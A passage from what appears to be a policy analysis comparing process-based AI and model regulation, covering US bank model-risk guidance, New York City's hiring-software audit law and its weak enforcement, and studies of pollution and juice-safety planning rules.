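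Someone other than the developers must then validate the model. The 2011 text explains why a bank can't rely only on the model's users to criticize it. Users tend to object to results that hurt them and accept results that help them, and they may conclude that a model is safe because its decisions have made money. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans has little reason to question a model that approves too many.

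In 2011 the agencies therefore wanted validators to have no stake in whether the model passed. They said an effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Banks could strengthen the incentives by paying validators for the quality of their reviews, and could give them influence through rank, reporting lines and explicit authority to challenge developers. To test that influence, the agencies suggested checking whether the bank had a record of changing models after validators objected, which is much better evidence than an organisation chart.

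Validation has three main parts. The first is a review of conceptual soundness, in which the validator judges whether the design makes sense by examining the choice of variables, the assumptions and the data, and by comparing the model with alternatives. For a scoring model, she might ask why the distance between an applicant's home and the nearest branch should predict repayment, and whether it is only a proxy for neighbourhood wealth. This review is harder for machine-learning models because they often have no theory to examine. The 2026 text suggests that banks might instead measure how much each input influences the result, or compare the model with others.

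The second, ongoing monitoring, checks that a model still works as the business, its customers and the economy change. The most useful evidence often comes from overrides, the cases in which an employee sets the model's result aside, and the Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks to study them. If loan officers often override the score, or if the loans they approve despite a poor score usually perform well, the model probably needs work. Banks should also compare a model's estimates with an outside benchmark, such as a credit bureau's data. Close agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, since both may share the same mistake.

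### Comparing predictions with defaults

The remaining part of validation, outcomes analysis, compares what a model predicted with what happened. If the lender's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default within a year, the lender should expect 200 defaults from 10,000 loans. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total usually differs from 200 by chance, is the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98, which is 14. The number of defaults would fall between 173 and 227 in about 95 years out of 100.

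At the end of the year the lender counts 260 defaults, 60 more than the model predicted. That gap is more than four standard deviations (60 ÷ 14 ≈ 4.3). If defaults were independent and the true rate were 2%, an excess this large would occur less than once in 10,000 years. Either the model or the assumption of independence is wrong, and the lender should order a review.

Borrowers don't default independently. A recession, a rise in interest rates or the closure of a large factory can push many of them into default together. Suppose the correlation between any two borrowers is only 0.001. Learning that one borrower had defaulted would then raise the estimated chance for another from 2% to about 2.1%, which sounds negligible. But 10,000 loans contain almost 50 million pairs of borrowers, and the small effects add up. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, becomes

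10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.001) ≈ 2,156,

so the standard deviation rises from 14 to about 46. The same 260 defaults are now only 1.3 standard deviations above the forecast, which means a bad year but not an extraordinary one.

Having more loans hardly helps a lender measure its default rate. If defaults were independent, a lender with a million loans could measure the rate ten times as precisely as one with 10,000. But borrowers all live through the same economy, so their defaults are correlated. With a correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation falls only from about 23% of the expected number of defaults to about 22%. The lender needs results from several years, including bad ones.

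So the count justifies a review but can't determine its outcome. The Federal Reserve and OCC used the term back-testing for this sort of comparison on data from outside the development period. They said that when results fall outside the expected range, the bank should find out whether the model omits something important or contains some other error, or whether the results are due to chance. They also suggested that banks look for clusters when testing forecasts of trading losses, and the same check is useful for loans. If most of the extra defaults come from one town where a factory closed, the model may still rank borrowers correctly everywhere else. If they are spread evenly across towns and months but concentrated among people with mid-range scores, the model is more likely to be at fault.

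How a model fails affects how the lender should fix it. If the model ranks borrowers well but underestimates every borrower's chance of default, the lender may only need to raise the estimates. If the borrowers it rated riskiest repay as often as those it rated safest, the lender needs a new model. The 2011 text also advised banks to compare the old and adjusted versions against real results before switching.

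The final result of a 30-year mortgage arrives too late to be much use. The 2011 guidance suggested early warning measures, such as how many borrowers miss a payment in the first few months. Neither text specifies how large a gap is too large. Each bank chooses its own thresholds, and a bank with wide ones will find fewer faults.

### Models from outside suppliers

Many banks buy their models from suppliers, who may keep the code and data secret. The AI Act places most of the duties for a scoring model on the supplier that sells it, while the bank guidance leaves responsibility with the bank that uses it.

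In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to require evidence from suppliers about how a product worked, how well it had performed in tests and where it might fail. A bank that couldn't see the code should rely more on changing the inputs and watching the results, and on comparing the model with others. It should also find out whether the supplier's data represented its own customers, since a model built from the records of borrowers in large cities may perform badly for a rural lender. And it should have a plan in case it lost the model because the supplier went out of business or ended the contract.

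The 2026 text keeps the duty to understand a purchased model and check it against results, but gives less detail on what to obtain from the supplier. A large bank can threaten to buy elsewhere if a supplier won't answer its questions. A small bank has less bargaining power, so it gains more from a law like the AI Act that requires suppliers to provide instructions and accuracy figures.

### What changed in 2026

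The main features of model risk management survived the revision, in a much shorter text of 12 pages instead of 21.

| Subject | 2011 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | Quantitative methods in general | Complex methods; not simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
| Banks | All supervised banks, allowing for their size and use of models | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Materiality | Important, but with no method for assessing it | Exposure combined with purpose |
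| Regular review | Each model at least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence | Detailed advice on pay, authority and separation from developers | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Board of directors | Approves policies, or delegates approval, with a review every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Outcomes analysis | Detailed advice on methods | Methods left to the bank |
| Purchased models | Evidence from the supplier and a contingency plan | An understanding of the product and continued monitoring |

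The scope of the 2011 text varied a little by agency. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), applied it to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to the bank's size and use of models. The FDIC generally exempted banks with less than $1 billion in assets when it adopted the text in 2017, according to *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

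The exclusion of generative AI and AI agents is new too, and so is the explicit statement that the guidance sets no enforceable standards.

Banks had complained that examiners treated flexible advice as fixed requirements. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), another law firm's comparison, reports that this affected small banks most. For example, the 2011 text let a bank complete its annual review by confirming earlier work, but in 2025 the OCC still had to tell small banks that they did not need to validate every model each year. Repeating a full validation of a simple model that hasn't changed takes skilled people away from more important models.

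The drawback of the revision is that it removed several simple checks for examiners, such as whether a bank reviewed a model in the past year or whether its directors approved a policy. Orrick points out that the agencies now consider the rigour of a review more important than the structure of the department that does it. That is sensible in principle, since a separate department can still produce a weak review, but a bank that wants a weak review will find it easier to arrange one if it isn't expected to have a separate department.

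The agencies also loosened the rules on using a model before validation. In 2011 they allowed this when a bank lacked data or faced similar obstacles, and as a temporary exception under other controls. The 2026 text gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a good reason, but most managers who want to launch a product can describe their need as urgent. The bank should still inform the people concerned and consider limiting the model's use.

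### Does managing a risk assume that someone should take it?

In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), the law professor Margot Kaminski argues that lawmakers accept too much when they treat AI's harms as risks to manage. She borrows the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's word "techno-correctionist" for the habit of trying to fix a technology so that people can use it, when it might be better not to use it at all. Her criticism covers both the draft AI Act and American proposals, so it isn't an argument for the European approach.

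The bank guidance partly answers this objection. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that a bank should reject a model whose faults are too severe to fix, and should stop or tightly restrict the use of any model with significant faults until it has fixed them. The 2026 text mentions adjusting, recalibrating and redeveloping models but not rejecting them. Even under the 2011 text, a validator would reject a model for doing its job badly, not because the job was wrong. A model that picks out customers desperate enough to accept a ruinous loan might pass every accuracy test. Kaminski is right on this point, and the obvious remedy is the targeted bans that Coglianese and Crum accept.

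She also argues that risk management works best on measurable harms, and rights are hard to measure. Lawyers disagree about what discrimination is. Some think the law should require the same treatment for everyone. Others think identical treatment can leave a disadvantaged group at the bottom, and that the law should prevent this. A lender could measure how often its model refuses members of each group, but it couldn't use those figures to decide which view to follow. A validation team that chooses a measure of fairness makes a political decision that looks like a technical one, and few outsiders will know about it.

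A process rule can make that decision visible by requiring the lender to record which measure it chose and why. A legislature can also choose the measure itself and leave the testing to the lender. Rights also depend on processes more than this objection suggests. An applicant can't easily tell that a model used her zip code as a substitute for her race. Finding out requires comparing thousands of decisions, and the lender has the data. A legal right to equal treatment does her little good unless someone is required to make that comparison.

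Kaminski also objects that risk regulation usually provides nothing for people it fails to protect. A validation report may lead the lender to correct its model next year, but it won't compensate the family that lost a house because of this year's version. Lawsuits can provide compensation, and regulators also learn from them about harms that firms missed or hid. This is a strong argument for keeping liability alongside process duties. It is not much of an argument against the duties themselves, unless a court treats compliance as a defence, which she notes has happened with medical devices in the United States.

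Kaminski's deepest doubt is whether firms will protect the public if nobody outside can see their work. She distinguishes several kinds of risk regulation, and bank model risk management most resembles the one she calls enterprise risk management, in which a firm organises itself to reduce its own risks. That approach depends on a culture in which employees dare to contradict their managers. Its supporters argue that people write more honestly about faults when the public won't read the result. Banking allows some outside scrutiny, because government examiners can read files that the public can't. This preserves some candour, but people affected by a model have to trust the examiner to protect their interests as well as the bank's.

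She concludes that lawmakers should keep risk regulation and add other tools to it, including individual rights and liability. She admits that the alternatives often fit the harms of AI poorly too.

### Whom the bank guidance protects

Bank supervisors wrote their guidance to keep banks sound. The Federal Reserve and OCC stated in 2011 that the bank as a whole ultimately bears model risk, which could lead to financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. In 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies narrowed the definition of model risk from "adverse consequences" to adverse financial ones. A borrower whom the model wrongly refuses is also harmed, but neither definition mentions that harm.

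The interests of a bank and its applicants can diverge even when a model works perfectly. Suppose a lender earns $500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $10,000 on one that defaults. It breaks even when the chance of default is about 4.8%, so it will refuse applicants with a 5% chance. Out of every 100 such applicants, 95 would have repaid. The model's 5% estimate is correct for all of them, and a validator who asks whether the model serves the bank's purpose will approve it.

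Outcomes analysis has the same bias. The lender learns about every bad loan it made, but almost nothing about the good loans it refused. It could find out by lending to a few rejected applicants at random, but it would expect to lose money on them. If defaults came in at 140 instead of 200, the lender would have good reason to investigate, since the model may be rejecting profitable customers. But a manager will feel much less pressure to investigate after an unusually good year than after a year with 260 defaults.

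A more accurate model can help both the bank and its customers. It would pick out more of the 95 people who would repay, and the bank would profit from lending to them. Preventing the extra 60 defaults in the earlier example would also keep 60 households out of trouble. But this shared benefit gives the bank no reason to correct an error that seriously harms an applicant and barely affects the bank.

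Another reply is that other laws protect customers, and bank supervisors should concentrate on banks. The 2026 text preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law that result from poor model management. The agencies also pay some attention to customers. A framework that the OCC (2026) gave its examiners in November, mainly for generative AI and agents, includes privacy and legal compliance among the 16 subjects to consider. But the OCC had also withdrawn older advice in April. *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance, lists among the withdrawn documents a 1997 text on examining credit-scoring models, whose appendix covered compliance as well as the bank's safety.

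The best reply is that process rules don't have to put the firm first. A legislature can tell a lender to look for harm to applicants, as the AI Act does, and the lender can use the same inventory, independent validators and outcome tests to find it. Coglianese and Crum similarly advise regulators to ask whether a firm's goals match the public's before deciding what to require of it. In credit scoring, looking for harm to applicants would mean ranking models partly by how much a wrong refusal would hurt them. A model for small emergency loans might then deserve a full validation, even if the portfolio were too small to concern the bank's directors.

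## Whether firms admit that a use-based rule covers them

An application-based rule protects people only if someone recognises that it covers a system, and the firm that would have to pay for compliance usually makes that judgment. The AI Act's high-risk duties haven't begun, so nobody can yet observe how well or how honestly providers classify their own systems. New York City offers better evidence because it has regulated hiring software since July 2023 and lets employers decide almost entirely for themselves whether the rules cover them.

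### What the New York law covers

The New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2021), better known as Local Law 144, applies to software that helps employers choose among job applicants or decide whom to promote. Using software for these decisions triggers requirements about process. Before an employer uses the tool, an independent auditor must have tested it for bias within the past year, and the employer must have posted a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, with each day of use counted separately.

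The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) pass a CV screening. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.98. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a convention called the four-fifths rule.

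Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, software that scores applicants for "culture fit" puts 64% of Hispanic applicants above the median score but 37.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.58. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the software without breaking Local Law 144, though it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The council defined a covered tool broadly. Its definition included any process derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. It excluded tools such as spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets. But the council left the department that enforces the law to decide how much help counts as substantial.

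The department chose a demanding test. Under its rule, software substantially assists a decision only if the employer

- relies on the output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a formula that gives 40% of the weight to the software's score, 35% to an interview and 25% to a work sample. The law covers the software because its score has the largest weight. If the employer switches the first two weights, the law no longer covers the software, although the score will still decide many close cases. Most employers probably don't have a formula. A recruiter who forms an impression from a score, a CV and a covering letter may not know how much weight she gave the score, and nobody else can know either.

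The department's notice says that an employer needs an audit even for a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage, with people making the final choice. If software ranks 1,000 applicants and recruiters read only the top 50, the employer has relied on the output alone to reject the other 950. The employer can avoid that conclusion by saying that someone glanced at every CV.

For the law to cover a tool, the computer must also at least partly choose the inputs or decide how much each one counts. *Auditing Work*, a study of the law's first months by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), points out that this excludes a tool whose weights a person set by hand, even if that person meant to discriminate.

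### How rulemaking narrowed the law

The department published its first draft in September 2022. The law firm Proskauer noted in *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law* (2022) that the draft narrowed some of the council's broader wording. A second draft followed in December, with changes to the definition that the department said would "ensure greater focus". The final version, in April 2023, counted slightly more software as machine learning because, as Proskauer noted, the department had dropped a condition about how developers refine a model with training and testing data. But the department kept the narrow test for substantial assistance, which matters more for most employers.

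Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the second draft. Software vendors and hiring platforms generally thought the law was too broad, while civil society groups thought it was too narrow. Many of the civil society groups wanted to remove the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep the condition, and it was kept.

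The researchers also interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, mostly auditors, between July 2023 and January 2024. Several complained that employers had too much freedom to interpret the law's scope, and one said the definition created "huge loopholes". Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

The evidence for the narrowing is good because anyone can compare the council's wording with the department's. The claim about most companies is weaker because it comes from interviews with auditors, not a count of companies, and auditors have a commercial interest in a law that covers more software. Some of the researchers had also taken part in the consultation. Still, auditors are among the few outsiders who hear employers discuss whether the law applies to them.

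### What 155 students found

In the autumn of 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues, a team based largely at Cornell University, tried to measure compliance from outside the firms. *Null Compliance* describes how they trained 155 students to act like careful job seekers. The students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending no more than 30 minutes on each. They looked for the audit report that the law requires and the notice telling candidates about the software. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

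| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than 5% of employers had posted an audit report, and only 11 had posted both documents. The students found the search frustrating. Their failed searches often covered 17 or more pages, and they struggled to tell an audit report from a privacy notice or a diversity statement. Real applicants would probably have even more trouble finding the documents.

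The sample isn't typical of New York employers. The researchers drew it mainly from those that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs. Small restaurants or warehouses may use different software or none. The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The search took place four months after enforcement began, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

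### Why a missing report does not prove a breach

Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for missing documents, so their study can't show that 95% of these employers were breaking the law. The text of the law and the department's rule determine whether each explanation is a breach.

| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no hiring software of this type | No |
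| It uses some but doesn't know about the law | Yes, if the software meets the definition |
| It has decided that its software falls outside the definition | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the software |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private to reduce its legal risk | Yes, if it uses software that meets the definition |
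| It sends candidates the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Probably, since the rule requires a clear and conspicuous place |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". If an employer hasn't posted a report, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law, because they don't know whether the law applies to it. Outsiders can count the posted reports, but they can't calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers should have posted one.

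Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. Another employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City to comply. That is a real effect of the law, but from outside it looks the same as a breach, because the employer has no report to post.

The reports that employers did publish are suspiciously good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors had told the same network of researchers that many, if not most, tools on the market fail the four-fifths test. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post the results. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but other people had saved it.

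An employer with a bad audit result has a good reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant or the federal agency that enforces discrimination law can use the figures against it. Withholding the report risks city fines that could in theory reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. But an employer that puts its chance of paying the full year's fines at one in a hundred faces an expected cost of about $5,500, which may be less than the price of the audit, let alone a lawsuit.

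### What the Comptroller's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that its system for enforcing the law was ineffective (report 2024-N-6, published 2 December 2025).

The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline (2026), a local news site. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling the city's 311 helpline. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about these tools were misrouted and never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

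Even a perfect helpline would miss most violations, because an applicant who never received a notice usually doesn't know that software scored her and so has no reason to complain. The employers that ignore the law most completely are therefore the least likely to attract complaints.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, says these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

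All 32 companies had already published a bias audit, so they had in effect admitted that the law might apply to them. The department had found their names in lists compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller found 17 potential violations where the department had found one, which shows that the department missed faults in documents it already had. The department hadn't fully investigated the 17. The Comptroller's result doesn't show how many other employers used covered tools and published nothing.

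One reason for the poor reviews was that the department didn't make full use of the help available. It had arranged for the city's technology office to advise on hard cases, but Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, report that it didn't consistently seek this advice when deciding whether a tool met the definition, which was the most difficult question it faced. DLA Piper adds that the department didn't use its own formal enforcement workbook.

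Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff concluded that the law did allow proactive enforcement but that the department rarely tried it. If the Comptroller is right, the department chose to rely on complaints.

### What the city has changed since

The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and tracking, and more use of the technology office. It also agreed to check whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and software demonstrations, which might show how much recruiters rely on the software.

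According to Timko and Schmidt, the agency refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited its limited resources. Limited resources were a fair reason, but the lack of evidence was a poor one, because an agency that doesn't look for violations will see little evidence of them.

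Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has run the department since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and an early focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

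Applicants can now file a complaint online without opening an account, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. Another bill would create an AI office with its own complaint portal.

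None of these changes alters the definition. The city's rules website still lists the test adopted in 2023, under *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. A better inspector will apply the test more accurately, but it will still not cover an employer that gives a score slightly less weight than the interview.

### Other governments that sort systems by use

New York's definition is unusually easy to escape, but uncertainty about scope is common. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, classified 106 business systems under draft versions of the AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and couldn't decide about the remaining 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

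Specialists did that exercise, and they faced no fine for a wrong answer. Their 40% figure is therefore good evidence that honest people could find the draft unclear, though an organisation that works with companies may have had some interest in saying so. Legislators later added the exceptions in Article 6(3), and the Commission has since drafted guidelines, so the figure is not an estimate for the present Act.

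The final EU AI Act would treat most of New York's disputed tools more simply. Software for filtering job applications is on its high-risk list, and its profiling rule normally stops a provider from claiming an exception. An employer couldn't avoid the Act by lowering the score's weight from 40% to 35%. Whether the Act applies depends mainly on a tool's intended purpose, which an inspector can read in the sales material, while New York's law depends on how much a recruiter actually relies on the score.

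Public bodies have less reason than companies to avoid coverage, since they don't lose sales or face the same lawsuits, but self-classification has caused difficulty for them too. Since 2020, Canada's federal departments have had to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they wholly or partly automate an administrative decision. The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring heavier duties, and at the top two a person must make the final decision. The department answers the questions itself and publishes the result.

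By early 2024, departments had published fewer than two dozen of these assessments. Joanna Redden, a researcher at Western University in Ontario, had compiled a register of about 300 automated tools, mostly federal, from news reports, parliamentary papers and freedom of information requests. The directive doesn't cover many of the 300, because it excludes older systems, pure research and tools that play no part in decisions about people, so it would be wrong to call the difference evasion. But the public couldn't tell which tools were excluded without a list of those that departments had considered and ruled out.

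In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies decide which of their uses qualify, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard in writing. An official can always say that the software was only one factor and so not a "principal basis", which is much the same argument that New York's "more than any other criterion" allows.

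American agencies also publish inventories of most of their AI uses, including those they consider low-risk. In the 2024 inventory, which used an earlier version of the label, they listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 as affecting people's rights or safety. A journalist could go through the other 1,500 or so and ask an agency why it had left a particular system unmarked. She couldn't do that with New York's employers, because those that consider themselves exempt don't have to publish anything.

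The AI Act's bans on certain uses should raise fewer questions of scope, since few firms would openly engage in the banned practices, but the bans are still too new to show whether that is true. Eight of the ten have applied since February 2025, and the Act has allowed fines for breaking them since August 2025, but many national governments missed the deadline that month for naming the responsible authorities. Regulators have sometimes already acted against the same conduct under older laws. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces collected from the internet, a practice the AI Act now also bans.

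### Four explanations for the missing reports

New York's few reports could result from honest uncertainty, narrow drafting, deliberate reclassification or weak inspection. These explanations call for different remedies, so it matters how well the evidence can distinguish them.

The evidence is strongest for weak inspection. Two teams looked at the same 32 companies, and one found at least 17 times as many possible problems as the other. The test calls and the unused workbook are further evidence. Weak inspection can't directly explain why employers decide that the law doesn't apply to them, but it makes that convenient decision safe, because they know that nobody is likely to check.

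The evidence that the law was drafted narrowly is nearly as strong, since the successive versions of the text are public. The narrow drafting explains how 23 of 26 employers could say that the law didn't cover them without any of them lying. Nobody knows how many employers the narrow test exempted, because nobody has counted how many use hiring software or measured how much weight they give it.

Some employers are honestly unsure whether the rule covers them. Wright and colleagues found one that posted a bias audit together with a long statement that its software wasn't a covered tool. Others told applicants that they didn't rely solely on such software, apparently believing that this exempted them. It doesn't, because the rule also covers a score that carries more weight than any other factor. An employer that wanted to hide its use of software would hardly have published an audit or told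 applicants about it.

Deliberate reclassification is the hardest to prove. It would mean that an employer knew its software was covered and described its hiring process differently to avoid the rule. The auditors' stories about clients who buried bad results are evidence of bad faith, but those clients had accepted that their tools were covered and then broke the duty to publish. An employer that really does rely less on software isn't reclassifying either. The rule gives employers a reason to do that, and Wright and colleagues acknowledge that this may be one of its benefits. The high impact ratios don't prove reclassification, because they could also result from employers hiding bad reports, avoiding audits of bad tools or buying better software.

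An investigator with access to an employer's records could find out more. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and recruiters interview 100 of them. If 95 of those 100 came from the software's top 100, the employer's claim that the score carried little weight would look doubtful. It could still be true, since good recruiters and good software might choose the same people. But if logs showed that nobody had opened the other 900 applications, the claim would be hard to defend. To show that the employer had acted deliberately, the investigator would also need emails or testimony about what its managers believed.

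Neither the students nor the Comptroller's staff had that sort of evidence about employers that had published nothing. The available data can establish that inspection was weak, the rule was narrowly drafted, and some employers were confused. Nobody has measured how many employers cheated, so the data can't support a confident claim that most did or that hardly any did.

### Would registers and inspections be enough?

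Defenders of application-based rules can fairly reply that New York tried the idea with almost no enforcement. Wright and colleagues propose a central collection of audit reports in a standard format, so that applicants would not have to search through 17 pages. A broader register could cover all hiring software. Employers would have to list even the software they consider exempt, with a sentence explaining why. An employer with no entry would then either use no hiring software or be breaking the rule, and inspectors could compare employers that had bought the same product but disagreed about whether it was exempt. The AI Act already requires something like this from providers that claim an exception from high-risk status.

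Inspectors could also look for violations without waiting for complaints. The Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for the names of companies that sold or used these tools, which is an easy way to start. Levine's department can demand documents, and its new analysts may be able to help make sense of them. The city would learn more about hidden use from ten well-chosen investigations of employers that had published nothing than from another review of 32 companies that had already come forward.

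These measures would help a great deal with weak inspection and somewhat with honest uncertainty, since published decisions would show employers what the rule covers. But a register depends on honest and complete entries. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up audit which found that New York City still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use, partly because it relies on the agencies to report them. A new office to examine those tools was due by June 2026, but by September the city had announced little about it beyond six positions in the budget. A city that can't fully list its own tools will need inspections to find those that thousands of private employers have left off the register.

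Registers and inspections also can't fix a narrow definition. An inspector who finds that an employer gives a score 35% of the weight and the interview 40% must close the case. Wright and colleagues therefore suggest defining the law's scope by the software's purpose, so that it covers any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use the result. Employers would then have little discretion over whether the law covers them, but some scores that recruiters barely look at would have to be audited. The change would also remove the law's incentive for employers to rely less on software.

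Other states have chosen broader triggers but lighter duties. Cunningham and Witt describe an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that requires employers to tell employees when they use AI for listed employment purposes, regardless of how much weight the output carries. It also forbids uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect. As of June 2026, Illinois had postponed its detailed rules on notices. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, will apply when the output is a substantial factor in a decision, even if it isn't the main one. It requires notices but no bias audit.

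This pattern may arise because employers have less reason to fight over the scope of a law that only requires a notice than over one that makes them pay for an audit and publish figures that a plaintiff could use. A legislature that wants a law to have both broad scope and demanding requirements should expect strong pressure to narrow the scope or weaken the requirements. In New York, the pressure was to narrow the definition, a change few voters would notice.

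Process-based rules only partly avoid this problem, because American banks also classify their own models. But examiners can inspect a bank's inventory without waiting for a complaint, so they have a record of any convenient classification, provided that the bank reports its models honestly. New York could ask employers for a similar inventory and still regulate hiring software based on its use.

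## Whether required processes reduce harm or only produce documents

A firm that accepts that a process-based rule covers it can still engage in paper compliance, producing the required documents and offices without changing the conduct the rule aims at. Most AI rules are too new to show how common this is. But American legislatures and agencies have required firms to plan how to prevent pollution and food contamination since the 1990s, and economists have studied whether the planning reduced these harms.

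### Factories that had to write a plan

During the 1990s, 14 states adopted rules that made factories review how they used toxic chemicals and set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. A cynic would expect rules that left these choices to the factories to achieve very little.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants under these rules with those at other plants. As an invented example, suppose a typical plant in a state with these rules cut its releases from 100 tonnes to 70, while a typical plant elsewhere cut them from 100 to 80. The first plant would probably have cut 20 tonnes without the rules, so their estimated effect is the other 10 tonnes.

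Bennear found that plants under the planning rules reduced their releases by more pounds than other plants. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing materials or equipment to create less waste. This is some evidence that the rules did more than produce documents, because paperwork alone would not change a plant's materials or equipment.

Caution is warranted mainly because the states chose to adopt these rules, and a state whose voters worry about pollution may also press its factories to pollute less in other ways. Following the same plants over time accounts for lasting differences between them, but not for a trend that would have separated the two groups of states even without the rules.

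The other problem is that the factories supplied the data. Bennear used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which a plant reports a chemical only if it handles more than a set quantity. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its reported releases of that chemical drop to zero although little has changed. Bennear knew about this problem and wrote a paper, as Lori Snyder, on how the thresholds affect the data from Massachusetts. It appears in conference proceedings from the EPA, the federal environmental regulator. In her 2007 study she also examined whether plants under the planning rules reported on fewer chemicals.

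*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also studied toxic releases, using differences in the dates and features of the state programmes. It reports strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution, and a significant effect from a 1990 federal pollution prevention act. The agreement between the two studies is reassuring, but both rely on what the factories reported.

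### Juice makers that had to find their hazards

Illness is harder for a firm to hide than a chemical release, because hospitals and health departments count the patients. In 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required juice makers to adopt the same kind of hazard plan that meat plants already had. The requirement took effect between 2002 and 2004, depending on business size.

Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used federal records of foodborne illness for 1998 to 2008 to estimate the rule's effect. Using the same kind of comparison as in the tonnes example, they concluded that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 juice-related illnesses a year. They also found that its benefits compared well with its costs.

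The estimate is less certain than its narrow range suggests. According to *Juice-Associated Outbreaks of Human Illness in the United States, 1995 through 2005*, the federal disease agency received reports of only 21 such outbreaks in those 11 years, or about two a year, so a single large outbreak could noticeably change a year's total. The rule was also part of a wider juice safety programme that the FDA had announced in 1997, and the rest of that programme may have caused some of the improvement.

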